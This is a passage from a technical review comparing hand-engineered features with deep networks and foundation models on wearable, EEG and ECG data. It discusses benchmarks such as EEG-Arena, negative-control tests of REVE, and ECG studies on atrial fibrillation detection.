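In tests of Google's LSM-2 by Xu and colleagues, the better method depended on the number of labels. In a study of 1,250 people, a linear probe on LSM-2 reached an AUROC of 0.754 for high blood pressure, compared with 0.624 for an ordinary network trained from scratch. For recognising 20 kinds of exercise, with about 100,000 labelled examples, the network trained from scratch did better, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.47 for the probe. These comparisons included no hand-engineered features.

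The researchers tried to explain the model's predictions by removing parts of its input. Removing the night lowered the F1 score for high blood pressure by 5%, while removing a daytime period lowered it by 0.4% on average. They link this to clinical evidence that night-time signals are informative. But their night lasts 12 hours and each daytime period lasts four, so some of the difference may come from removing three times as much data. With XGBoost's features, a researcher can at least name the quantity behind a prediction, such as night-time heart rate.

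### What the labels measure

Most labels in OpenMHC are survey answers, and some are more reliable than others. When people answered the diabetes question twice, about 17 weeks apart on average, 98.5% gave the same answer. Only 31% did for the question about their sense of purpose in life. Feelings change, but a model cannot predict a single answer that unstable very well from months of data, whatever features it uses.

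Other labels have misleading names. "Hypertension" means that someone is being treated for hypertension. "Sleep duration" is how much sleep people say they need, which a watch cannot measure. LSM-2's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.07, and XGBoost's at 0.03.

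## Brain recordings: engineered features, task-specific networks and foundation models

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals are tiny, usually a few tens of microvolts. Hospital caps have about 20 electrodes in standard positions, and research caps may have 64 or more. Neurologists look for signs of epilepsy in the recordings, and sleep technicians use them to assign a sleep stage to each 30-second segment. Engineers use them in brain–computer interfaces, which let someone move a cursor by imagining a hand movement.

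Clinicians had read EEG by eye for decades before anyone trained a network on it, so its hand-engineered features have a firmer basis in physiology than those for phone and watch data. But EEG is hard to classify because each electrode picks up a mixture of many brain sources, blinks and muscle activity, and the mixture changes with head shape and cap position. Many labelled datasets also contain fewer than a hundred people.

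### Rhythms, spatial filters and covariance matrices

The most common EEG feature is band power, the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies. Welch's method estimates it by cutting the window into overlapping segments, computing a Fourier transform of each and averaging the squared magnitudes. This gives a power spectrum S(f), and the power between frequencies f₁ and f₂ is

P = Σ S(f) Δf, summed over f₁ ≤ f < f₂,

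where Δf is the spacing between neighbouring frequencies. The usual bands are delta (0.5–4 Hz), theta (4–8), alpha (8–13), beta (13–30) and gamma (30–45). Dividing each band's power by the total gives relative band power. Suppose someone sitting with closed eyes has 20, 10, 50, 15 and 5 µV² in the five bands, so relative alpha power is 0.50. In Alzheimer's disease the rhythms tend to slow down. If 25 µV² moved from alpha to theta, relative alpha would fall to 0.25 and relative theta would rise from 0.10 to 0.35. An amplifier that doubled every voltage would multiply all five powers by four and leave the relative powers unchanged.

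Hjorth parameters summarise a signal x without a Fourier transform. Activity is the variance of x. Mobility is √(var(x′)/var(x)), where x′ is the rate of change of x. It equals 2πf for a pure sine wave of frequency f. Complexity is the mobility of x′ divided by the mobility of x, which is 1 for a pure sine wave and larger for irregular signals. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) collects 63 established features in six families: waveform shape, the spectrum, fluctuations of power over time, irregularity, coupling between slow and fast rhythms, and relations between channels.

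Features computed one electrode at a time cannot undo the mixing of sources. When someone imagines moving their left hand, rhythms between about 8 and 30 Hz weaken over the right motor cortex, but every electrode there also records other activity. Common spatial patterns (CSP) looks for weighted sums of electrodes that separate two classes as clearly as possible. The engineer filters the recordings to one frequency band, so that variance and band power are the same thing, and computes the average covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the two classes. CSP then finds the weights w that make the ratio

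λ = (wᵀC₁w) / (wᵀC₂w)

as large or as small as possible. These are the solutions of C₁w = λC₂w. The logarithm of the variance of each chosen sum becomes a feature for a linear classifier. Filter-bank CSP repeats the procedure in several frequency bands and selects the most useful results. An expert fixes the form of these features, but their weights come from labelled data.

Riemannian methods skip the spatial filters and classify the covariance matrix itself, which for 22 electrodes contains 253 distinct numbers. They compare two matrices A and B by the distance

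d(A, B) = √(Σ (ln λᵢ)²),

where the λᵢ are the solutions of Bw = λAw, the same kind of ratios that CSP uses. CSP keeps only the most extreme ratios, and the distance adds up all of them.

If two uncorrelated electrodes have variances of 4 and 4 in one recording and 2 and 8 in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, their logarithms are −0.69 and 0.69, and the Riemannian distance between the covariance matrices is 0.98. The ordinary distance between the matrix entries is √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, and the doubling contributes more to it than the halving. If the amplifier doubled all the voltages in both recordings, the ordinary distance would grow to 17.9 and the Riemannian distance would stay at 0.98. The Riemannian distance also stays the same if the sources mix differently on the scalp, as long as the mixing changes in the same way in both recordings.

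The simplest Riemannian classifier finds the average matrix of each class and gives a new window the label of the nearest one. It has no learning rate, needs no pretraining and works with few examples. If the cap shifts between training and testing, the new window's matrix changes but the class averages don't, so the invariance no longer helps. Engineers then usually re-centre each person's matrices around a common point, which requires recordings from that person but no labels.

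### Early networks against engineered features

In 2017, Schirrmeister and colleagues designed the shallow network described earlier to imitate filter-bank CSP, and compared that method with their networks on recordings of people moving or imagining movements. A deeper convolutional network averaged 84.0% accuracy and filter-bank CSP 82.1%. The deeper network needed several recent training techniques to reach that accuracy, including training on many overlapping crops of each trial. The team found that it relied on power in the alpha, beta and high gamma bands, which an engineer would also have computed. They trained a separate model for each person and tested it on later recordings from the same person, not on new people.

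Gemein and colleagues (2020), in *Machine-learning-based diagnostics of EEG pathology*, compared the two approaches on a clinical problem with much more data, classifying about 3,000 recordings from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia as normal or abnormal. They trained standard classifiers on a large set of computed features, and also trained several end-to-end networks. Accuracies fell between 81% and 86%. The official test set has 276 recordings, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points and much of that range could be chance. Both approaches relied on similar information, such as delta and theta power near the temples. Gemein and colleagues suggested that accuracy on this task might never get far beyond 90%, because the experts who label the recordings don't fully agree with one another.

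Foundation models, which learn from unlabelled recordings, brought modest improvements in early results. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?*, a 2025 comparison on brain–computer interface tasks, reports that they improved on ordinary deep networks by only 0.5% while using millions of weights instead of thousands. *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) describes evaluation in the field as fragmented, with researchers testing their models under different settings for each task.

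### EEG-Arena: thirty foundation models

Chen, Peng and colleagues released EEG-Arena, a common testing framework, in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (September 2026). It covers 30 foundation models (counting different sizes of the same model), 25 baselines and 57 tasks from 23 datasets. The tasks include imagined movement, sleep staging, clinical diagnosis, emotion recognition and identifying which of two speakers someone is listening to. For each task, all the models use the same training, validation and test data. The team left out results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset.

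They ranked the models on each task by three scores: accuracy averaged over the classes, macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. They then averaged the ranks over tasks. They ranked the models separately for bipolar recordings, in which each channel is the voltage difference between two nearby electrodes, and for recordings in which all electrodes share a reference.

Foundation models ranked ahead on most tasks in both groups. On recordings with a shared reference, the best models included REVE-base (69 million weights), the small version of ST-EEGFormer (33 million) and LEAD (3 million). On bipolar recordings, the three versions of BIOT, with 3.3 million weights each, had the lowest average ranks. SleepEEGNet, a network trained from scratch, reached the top five on more bipolar tasks than any other model, partly because it could be run on more of them.

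This is good evidence that pretrained networks beat networks without pretraining, but very little evidence about hand-engineered features, because 24 of the 25 baselines are deep networks. The exception is YASA, a sleep-staging tool built on spectral features, which can be used only on the sleep tasks. The baselines include no CSP or Riemannian classifier for the imagined-movement tasks and no band-power classifier for the clinical ones. Each foundation model also received its own recommended filtering and scaling, while the baselines were all preprocessed the same way.

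Six of the 23 test datasets come from Temple University Hospital, as does 44% of REVE's pretraining data. Even when the test recordings and patients are new, REVE has therefore already been trained on data from the same hospital and equipment.

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning ten pretrained models and training the same ten designs from random weights on the same labels. With all the labels, all ten designs scored higher with pretraining, by 8.2 points on average. With only 2% of the labels, the average gain was 0.4 points. One would expect a larger gain with fewer labels, since pretraining is meant to replace missing labels, and in activity recognition Yuan and colleagues saw their largest gain on the smallest dataset. Perhaps 2% of the labels in these datasets is too few for either version to learn much.

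Larger models did not reliably do better. REVE-base outscored REVE-large, which has 408 million weights, and the small ST-EEGFormer beat versions three and ten times its size. With the design of REVE-base fixed, increasing its pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours raised the average score after fine-tuning by 6.7 points on people who were also in the training set and by 4.2 points on new people. The gain on new people works out to about 0.75 points per doubling of the data.

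Classifying recordings from new people is still the main difficulty. In one task, a classifier has to decide whether someone is listening to the speaker on their left or right. The shallow network from 2017 reached 67.7% when the training data included the people it was tested on, but 49.1% on new people, where guessing gives 50%. The other networks trained from scratch also did no better than chance on new people.

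### Foundation models against decoders that are not networks

In *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared eight foundation models with compact networks and with classical decoders that use no neural network, a comparison that EEG-Arena mostly lacks. They used 11 tasks and six protocols, which ranged from plentiful pooled data to very little data. One of the foundation models was their own ST-EEGFormer, a masked autoencoder (like LSM-2) that they pretrained on more than eight million segments.

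Fine-tuned foundation models did well when there was plenty of data from many people. When data were scarce, they often failed to beat compact networks significantly, and sometimes failed to beat the classical decoders too. Linear probes were weak throughout, results varied a lot between tasks, and larger networks were not clearly better. According to a summary by VSC, the Flemish supercomputing centre, the foundation models also had no consistent advantage when transfer was difficult.

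A test with few people can miss a real advantage of several points, so a non-significant difference does not show that two methods perform equally well. But a pretrained network with tens of millions of weights takes far more computation to run than a covariance matrix and a distance, so in practice choosing the network should require evidence that it is more accurate.

Although their headline results differ, both benchmarks found that pretraining helps mainly when many labels are available, and neither found that larger models were consistently better. ST-EEGFormer also ranked near the top of EEG-Arena. The benchmarks disagree mainly on whether simpler methods belong in the comparison. *EEG-Bench* supports including them for clinical work. It compares foundation models with simpler ones on 11 diagnostic tasks, from epilepsy to Parkinson's disease, and reports that the simpler models often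 remain competitive, especially under clinical distribution shift.

### Testing REVE with negative controls

In a July 2026 study, a single researcher examined such clinical claims more closely using negative controls, which repeat an experiment with the supposed cause removed. If the result still appears, something else produced it. The researcher froze five foundation models, trained linear probes on their output and compared the scores with those of hand-engineered features.

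The simple feature set has nine numbers per channel: relative power in five bands, the three Hjorth parameters and the entropy of the spectrum. Two further summaries bring the total to 173 features for 19 channels. An extended set adds measures of irregularity, wavelet energy and coherence between channels, for 291 in all. Neither set contains CSP or Riemannian features.

The table shows AUROC. The last column gives the highest score among the other four foundation models, excluding any pretrained on the test dataset or closely related data.

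| Task | Test data | Simple features | Extended features | REVE | REVE with random weights | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 people | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.828 | – | 0.836 (BIOT) |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 59 people | 0.671 | 0.643 | 0.767 | 0.574 | 0.687 (BIOT) |
| Healthy, mild impairment or dementia | 1,187 recordings | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.568 | 0.667 | 0.677 (BIOT) |
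| Awake or asleep | 14 people | 0.686 | 0.675 | 0.623 | – | 0.683 (CBraMod) |
| Seizure or not | 23 people | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.792 (LaBraM) |

The study also used the normal-or-abnormal task from Temple University Hospital, on which REVE scored 0.845 and the features 0.747. This comparison is weak evidence because REVE was tested on a different sample of windows, and all five models had been trained on recordings from the same hospital.

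#### Dementia

The Alzheimer's recordings come from a public dataset of 88 people, with the same three groups that Zanola and colleagues classified. In distinguishing healthy people from Alzheimer's patients, REVE scored about two points higher than the simple features and less than one point lower than the extended ones. Comparing REVE only with band power would have shown a small advantage for the foundation model. BIOT's lead over the extended features is 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −6.2 to 6.3.

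These scores count each four-second window as a separate case, although the 13,170 windows came from 65 people and each was labelled with its person's diagnosis. When the researcher combined the predictions for each person, which is closer to what a doctor needs, the simple features moved ahead of REVE, 0.878 to 0.867.

REVE led by 9.6 points at telling Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, with an interval from −3.2 to 23.4. The lead may be real, but the dataset's 59 people are too few to establish it. In another check, the researcher shuffled the diagnoses among the people 100 times and retrained a probe on each person's average REVE output. The probe's AUROC was 0.670 with the real diagnoses and averaged 0.517 with the shuffled ones, but the shuffled scores varied so much that the p-value was 0.099.

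The third dementia task uses recordings from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul, which were not in the pretraining data of any of the five models. The simple features beat all five models by 5.7 to 20.7 points. Some patients contributed more than one recording, so in the main test the same patient could appear in both the training and test data. The dataset's publishers mark some of this overlap. On a test set of 172 recordings without the marked overlap, logistic regression on the simple features scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565.

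The size of this gap may partly reflect the scale of the input. This was the only dataset whose recordings the researcher did not standardise, and the frozen REVE received them in volts, with typical values around 0.00001. According to Chen and colleagues, REVE's intended preprocessing standardises each session, which brings the values close to 1. Changing the units does not affect relative band power, as the amplifier example showed, but it can affect the output of a trained network.

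A further experiment fits this suspicion. The researcher adapted REVE's weights to labelled Western recordings and tested it again on the Korean ones, this time in microvolts. It scored 0.707, and it scored 0.704 when the labels used for adaptation were scrambled and so carried no information about dementia. Most of the improvement over 0.568 must therefore come from something other than the labels, perhaps the units or the different classifier used in these tests. Both scores are below the simple features' 0.734.

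#### Random weights and the source of a recording

A network with random weights is a useful control because it still filters and combines the signal, much as ROCKET does, so its output carries some information. If a pretrained network does no better than the same network with random weights, pretraining has contributed nothing that the probe can use.

Pretrained REVE beat its random copies by 10.2 points on seizures and by 19.3 on Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia. On the Korean recordings the random copies were better by 9.7 points, although the unit problem may have affected this comparison too. BIOT scored 0.836 for Alzheimer's disease, the best of any model on that task, but a BIOT with random weights scored 0.835. The architecture and the probe reached almost the same score without pretraining, so reporting only the first score would have wrongly credited pretraining for the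 result.

The researcher then trained probes to identify whether a recording came from the public dementia dataset or the Korean one. All five models gave an AUROC of 1.000. The result held when the probe received only 50 numbers per recording and when each dataset contributed 88 cases. With shuffled dataset labels, the score dropped to about 0.5, which is chance level. For REVE, filtering both sets of recordings to 0.5–40 Hz and standardising every window lowered the score only to 0.999, and two Western datasets were just as easy to tell apart.

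Devices, filters, countries and patient groups differ between these datasets, so the test cannot show which of them the models detect. If most of the dementia patients in a combined dataset come from one hospital and most of the healthy people from another, a probe can score well by identifying the hospital. The study reports no such test for the hand-engineered features, which might well reveal the source too.

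Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models*, found that the output of such models reflects who a person is more strongly than what the person is doing. They connect this to the training objective, which is to fill in hidden stretches of the signal. EEG power falls steeply as frequency rises, so a network can remove most of its error by getting the slow waves right. Fast rhythms, which matter for imagined movement, contribute little to that error.

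#### Seizures

REVE's clearest positive result is on seizures. The recordings come from children with epilepsy that drugs did not control, and the task is to distinguish windows during a seizure from other windows in the same recordings. The researcher tested on one patient at a time after training on the rest. REVE averaged 0.793, against 0.700 for the simple features (p = 0.012) and 0.691 for its random copies. With shuffled labels, the same procedure gave 0.502. The score hardly changed when the researcher left out the 30 seconds around each seizure or drew the seizure-free windows from all the files.

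But the study does not show that REVE beats the best available features. The extended set with gradient-boosted trees, which the researcher added after seeing the first results, reached 0.739. REVE leads it by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. The pipeline also standardised each window separately, which erased its amplitude. Seizures often make the signal much larger, so an engineer would normally start with amplitude, but the researcher could not recover it from the stored data.

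REVE takes the position of each electrode on the head as input, but another flaw in the pipeline gave it wrong positions for most channels. Each channel in these bipolar recordings has two electrodes, and the coordinates matched one of them in only 6 of 18 channels. REVE's true performance on seizures may therefore be higher than 0.793. BIOT scored 0.875, but its pretraining data included this dataset.

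### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Foundation models win in EEG-Arena, which compares them with networks. The negative-control study and Yang and colleagues' benchmark also compare them with simpler methods, and there they often fail to win clearly. The results also depend on which simple method is used. The extended features erased REVE's lead on Alzheimer's disease but did worse than the simple ones on frontotemporal dementia and sleep, so no single feature set is suitable for every comparison.

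Another part comes from freezing the models. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models in their main ranking, while the negative-control study relied mainly on probes. Yang and colleagues found linear probes weak throughout, so the negative-control study probably understates what REVE could do after fine-tuning on enough labelled data. Data from 65 people are probably not enough, since the foundation models gained little in EEG-Arena when labels were few.

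Which model scores best can depend on the unit of evaluation, as it did for Alzheimer's disease. Most of EEG-Arena's clinical tasks use scores for windows of a few seconds. This suits seizures, which start and stop. But when a diagnosis applies to the whole person, a model can raise its window score by being right many times about the same few patients. EEG-Arena's average ranks, like those in the bake-offs, also don't show how large the differences between models are.

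Shift between hospitals is harder to compare because neither study tested it fully. In EEG-Arena, each model receives labelled examples from the dataset on which it is tested. Similarly, the probes in the Korean test trained on other Korean recordings, and only the pretraining data came from elsewhere. Neither study ran the harder test that Bento and colleagues used for activity recognition, in which the model gets no labels from the new dataset, as would happen if a hospital used a classifier trained elsewhere.

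### Engineered features inside the foundation models

If foundation models and hand-engineered features often score about the same, the models may have learned those features. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* tests this on three fine-tuned models (CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM), five clinical tasks and the 63 features listed earlier. All 945 combinations of model, task and feature go through the same steps, and no person appears in both the training and test sets.

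The first step fits a linear model that predicts a feature, such as relative alpha power, from the output of each layer of the network. If the prediction is clearly better than for a shuffled copy of the feature, the network contains that feature. This was true for 847 of the 945 combinations. Frequency features were the easiest to recover, with a median R² between 0.7 and 0.85. Yao and colleagues tested the activity network in a similar way and found that it had lost much of this information. That network was trained only on labels, so pretraining on whole recordings may preserve the information here.

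A network can contain a feature without using it, so the next step removes it and checks whether performance drops. At the layer where the feature is easiest to recover, the researchers find the directions Π in which the layer's output h varies together with the feature, and replace h with

h′ = h − (h − μ)Π,

where μ is the average output. The remaining layers then run as usual. Suppose a layer has just two outputs with averages of 1 and 2, and only the first varies with alpha power. For a window with outputs 5 and 3, the edited outputs are 1 and 3. The first no longer reveals anything about alpha power and the second is intact.

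The researchers counted a feature as used if removing it lowered the test score reliably, after correcting for testing 63 features, and by more than removing a random set of directions did. That held in 648 combinations, or 68.6%. In another 199, the network contained the feature but did not measurably rely on it. All three models used 50 of the 63 features on at least two tasks.

The 68.6% probably overstates how many separate features the networks use, because many of the features are strongly correlated, especially the band powers and their ratios. Removing one feature also removes part of those correlated with it. The researchers checked for this by keeping one feature from each correlated group, which barely changed the average effect of a feature family. The check doesn't show which feature in a group the network depends on.

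The last step trains logistic regression on the features that a model uses and asks how much of the model's performance they recover:

closure = (score of the features − score of random numbers) / (score of the model − score of random numbers).

On a task that separates seizures, abnormal slowing and normal background, the features scored a macro-F1 of 0.618, compared with 0.268 for random numbers and 0.932 for CSBrain. The features closed 0.350/0.664, or 53%, of the gap between random numbers and the model. The average over the 15 pairs of model and task was 79%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any sensible features would close a good part of a gap measured from random numbers.

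The table gives AUROC for depression, seizures and stress, and macro-F1 for the other two tasks. The band energies are 30 numbers that describe only the five standard bands.

| Task | Band energies | All 63 features | CSBrain | CBraMod | LaBraM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Sleep stages | 0.661 | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Seizures | 0.881 | 0.843 | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.889 |
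| Seizure, slowing or background | 0.693 | 0.630 | 0.932 | 0.766 | 0.700 |
| Stress | 0.686 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.884 | 0.800 |

On depression, the models barely improve on band energies, which score 0.98 alone. That score suggests that the two groups in the dataset differ in some simple way, which may or may not be depression. On each of the other tasks, at least one model clearly beats band energies. CSBrain's 24-point lead over them on the seizure-and-slowing task is far too large to attribute to a weak baseline, unless the test set is very small.

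LaBraM's advantage is much less convincing. On the two tasks that involve seizures, it beat the 30 band energies by less than a point. All 63 features, which include the band energies, did worse on those tasks than the band energies alone, probably because the extra features led logistic regression to overfit. The researchers used one fixed penalty for every task, and a tuned penalty or gradient-boosted trees might have narrowed the gap to the foundation models. The remaining gap on stress and on the seizure-and-slowing task could therefore come from signals nobody has yet described, combinations of known features that a linear classifier cannot express, or an untuned classifier.

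## Heart recordings: large labelled collections and signs that experts did not know

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors have read ECGs by eye for about a century, and computer programs have helped them for more than 50 years, so the hand-engineered features are well established. Hospitals also store the recordings with the doctors' diagnoses, which has given some research teams hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled examples. If networks are limited by a shortage of labels, they should outperform hand-engineered features on ECGs.

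### What clinicians and programs measure

A heartbeat appears on an ECG as three waves. The small P wave comes from the atria, the upper chambers of the heart. The tall, narrow QRS complex comes from the ventricles, which pump the blood out. The T wave follows as the ventricles recover. A standard hospital recording lasts about ten seconds and has 12 leads, which show the same beats from different directions. Handheld devices and patches usually record a single lead.

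Most features are distances and heights on this trace:

- **RR interval:** the time from one QRS complex to the next, which gives the heart rate.
- **PR interval:** the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex.
- **QRS duration:** how long the ventricles take to activate.
- **Amplitudes and axis:** the height of each wave and the main direction in which the activation travels.

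Many diagnoses depend on whether one of these quantities crosses a threshold. For example, a PR interval above 200 milliseconds is a first-degree block, and an otherwise normal rhythm faster than 100 beats a minute is sinus tachycardia. Programs such as the University of Glasgow's find the waves, measure them and apply rules like these.

Atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, has no such simple threshold, but its signs are well known. The atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave disappears and the beats come irregularly. One measure of irregularity is the root mean square of successive differences,

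RMSSD = √(mean of (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)²).

Suppose one person's RR intervals are 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78 seconds, and another's are 0.62, 0.95, 0.71, 1.04 and 0.68. Both average 0.80 seconds, or 75 beats a minute, but RMSSD is 25 milliseconds for the first person and 318 for the second.

### Eight thousand recordings

The 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge tested how well programs could recognise atrial fibrillation in short single-lead recordings (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*). The company AliveCor donated 12,186 recordings, mostly about 30 seconds long, that owners of its handheld device had made. The organisers released 8,528 for training and kept 3,658 hidden for testing. Each entry had to label a recording as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or too noisy to read. The final score was the average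 F1 over the first three classes.

Seventy-five teams entered, and four shared first place with a rounded score of 0.83. The winners listed by PhysioNet (2017) include one entry built on time and frequency features and one hybrid, ENCASE. A standard random forest on well-chosen features did as well as the more complex methods. Clifford and colleagues suggest that 8,528 recordings were perhaps too few to give those methods an advantage. The top 11 entries were within 0.02 of each other, so their exact order means little.

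Hand-engineered features did not prevent overfitting. The winning entry that used time and frequency features scored 0.97 on the training data and 0.83 on the hidden data, the same drop as ENCASE.

Uncertain labels probably limited every method's score. The organisers picked the 1,129 test recordings on which the best programs disagreed most and asked eight experts to label them again. Agreement among the experts was only 0.245 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A weighted vote of 45 entries still raised the score to 0.87, so the entries made partly different mistakes.

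### Ninety thousand recordings, then two million

Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used over ten times as many recordings in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*. They trained a 34-layer convolutional network on 91,232 single-lead recordings from 53,549 patients who had worn a patch, usually for one to two weeks. The network takes the raw signal and, about every 1.3 seconds, assigns it to one of 12 classes (ten rhythm disorders, normal rhythm or noise).

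The test used recordings from 328 new patients. A committee of cardiologists agreed on the correct labels, and six other cardiologists labelled the same recordings individually. The network's average AUROC was 0.97, and its average F1 was 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the individual cardiologists. Its F1 was lower than theirs on ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, but it detected 94% of those cases, while they detected 78%.

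This shows that a network can read rhythms about as well as a specialist, but the study did not test a classifier trained on hand-engineered features. The only comparison is indirect. Hannun and colleagues also retrained the same network on the 2017 challenge data without changing its settings, and it scored 0.83, level with the winners. The network and the features were therefore tied with 8,528 recordings, and nobody measured how the features would have done with 91,232.

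Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used far more data in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*: 2.3 million recordings from 1.7 million patients of a public telehealth service in Brazil. Their network detects six abnormalities: first-degree block, right and left bundle branch block (a delay on one side of the ventricles), a normal rhythm that is too slow or too fast, and atrial fibrillation. On 827 test recordings, its F1 ranged from 0.87 to 1.00, while cardiology residents scored between 0.77 and 0.95. Most of the differences were not significant because some abnormalities were rare, with atrial fibrillation appearing in only 13 of the test recordings.

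A cardiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that most involved borderline measurements. For example, the network sometimes diagnosed a slow rhythm when the heart rate was slightly above the cut-off of 50 beats a minute. A program that measures the rate can apply the cut-off exactly, but a network has to approximate it from examples, and this one was still inexact after training on two million of them.

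The training labels also relied partly on measurements. Ribeiro and colleagues combined the doctors' written reports with the output of the Glasgow program, then applied fixed rules, such as rejecting a diagnosis of fast rhythm when the measured rate was below 100 beats per minute. The network therefore learned, in part, to reproduce a program based on hand-engineered features.

### Features and a network on the same two million

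Zvuloni, Read and colleagues (2022), in *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning*, made the comparison missing from these studies. On the same Brazilian collection, they compared the network from Ribeiro and colleagues with a random forest trained on up to 557 features, mainly 23 measures of beat timing and 22 of wave shape per lead. They also built a hybrid that joined selected engineered features to the network's learned ones before the final layers.

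| Task | Score | Random forest on features | End-to-end network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose six abnormalities | Mean AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Predict atrial fibrillation within five years | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Estimate the person's age | R² | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On diagnosis, the random forest using hand-engineered features matched the network even with two million training recordings. The forest reached its best score with about 100,000 recordings, while the network needed about 500,000 to do as well. For predicting atrial fibrillation, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.85 with 100,000 recordings, and the network needed about seven times as many. On the smaller sets, Zvuloni and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the full data, which may have hurt the network's results.

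In estimating patients' age, however, the network had an average error of 6.3 years, compared with 10.6 for the forest, and it did better at every training size. By the argument about bias and variance, fixed features should do best when examples are few, but only if they contain the relevant information. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute the gap to the features, which experts designed to find heart disease, not to estimate age.

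The researchers also report that all the differences on the diagnosis task are statistically significant, but even a tiny difference would pass their test. They scored each method on 1,000 random subsets of the test recordings and compared the two sets of 1,000 scores. The diagnosis test set includes only 11 to 28 single-diagnosis examples of most abnormalities, too few to distinguish a score of 0.92 from 0.91.

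### Atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking recording

Atrial fibrillation often comes and goes. If the heart is beating normally during the recording, the ECG doesn't show the irregular beats and missing P waves that doctors use to diagnose the disease. Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network to identify people with the disease from these normal-rhythm recordings. They reasoned that the disease changes the structure of the atria, for example through scarring, and that these changes might leave faint traces in an ordinary ECG. Other researchers had tried single measures such as the PR interval and the variation in P wave length, but none predicted the disease well enough to be useful.

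The team collected 649,931 ECGs with normal rhythm from 180,922 patients of the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Patients counted as positive if the clinic had ever recorded atrial fibrillation in them. For these patients, the researchers used normal recordings made no earlier than 31 days before the first recorded episode. They split the data by patient and tested the network on one ten-second recording from each of 36,280 new patients, of whom 3,051 were positive.

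The network's AUROC was 0.87. At the chosen threshold it correctly identified 79.0% of the positive patients and 79.5% of the negative ones. This gave about 2,410 true positives and 6,800 false positives, so roughly one in four people it flagged had recorded atrial fibrillation. The true proportion may be higher, because some of the other flagged patients probably had episodes that nobody recorded. Taking the highest score across all of a patient's normal recordings from the first month raised the AUROC to 0.90.

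#### How much of the sign was unknown

The best argument for learned features in this field is that they can detect a disease that leaves no visible sign on the recording, but the study doesn't identify what the network found. More than half of the positive recordings were made within a week of the recorded episode, and many were made after it. When the team tested only the first normal recording after an episode, AUROC was 0.90. In *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* (2022), Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues also got their best results when they included recordings made after the episode. Recognising someone who has just had atrial fibrillation may be easier than predicting a first episode.

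Attia and colleagues' network could also partly be detecting that patients had started taking heart-rhythm drugs. They mention earlier work in which networks estimated levels of such drugs from an ECG. Age could contribute too, because atrial fibrillation is more common in older people and a network can estimate age from an ECG quite well.

Attia and colleagues also did not compare their network with a classifier that combines many known features, so they rule out only single measures. Zvuloni and colleagues' random forest, which combined 100 selected features, scored within 0.01 of their own network at predicting atrial fibrillation over the next five years. The feature list for that task also included self-reported clinical information such as age, while the network received only the ECG, so the forest's score may partly reflect that extra information. The two studies also differ in patients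 and time span. Still, the result suggests that much of the "invisible" sign may consist of familiar measurements that doctors cannot combine by eye.

*Atrial fibrillation risk prediction* (Biton and colleagues, 2021) reports a gain from combining sources on the same Brazilian data. A classifier that used hand-engineered features, learned features and patient records reached an AUROC of 0.909, against 0.839 for the best single source. Biton and colleagues attribute the gain to combining human knowledge with deep learning. Zvuloni and colleagues, whose own hybrid did not help, attribute it to pretraining, because Biton's network had first learned to detect atrial fibrillation on more than a million other recordings. Neither study varied the two factors separately, so both explanations remain possible.

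Networks have also detected conditions that doctors do not normally read from an ECG. An earlier network by Attia's group detected a weakly pumping left ventricle in people without symptoms, with an AUROC of 0.93. *Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data*, a 2019 study of 1.8 million recordings, reports that a network predicted death within a year from the traces alone, with an AUROC of 0.830. Adding age and sex raised this only to 0.847, perhaps because the network could already infer much of that information from the traces.

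#### Later tests

The Mayo network did worse on a harder question. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms*, a population-based test of its ability to predict new cases gave a c-statistic of about 0.69. (The c-statistic is the equivalent of AUROC for events that happen at different times.)

Noseworthy and colleagues then ran a prospective trial, published in 2022, in which 1,003 older patients with stroke risk factors and no known atrial fibrillation wore heart monitors for up to 30 days. Atrial fibrillation was more common among the patients whom the network had rated high-risk. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found it in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%).

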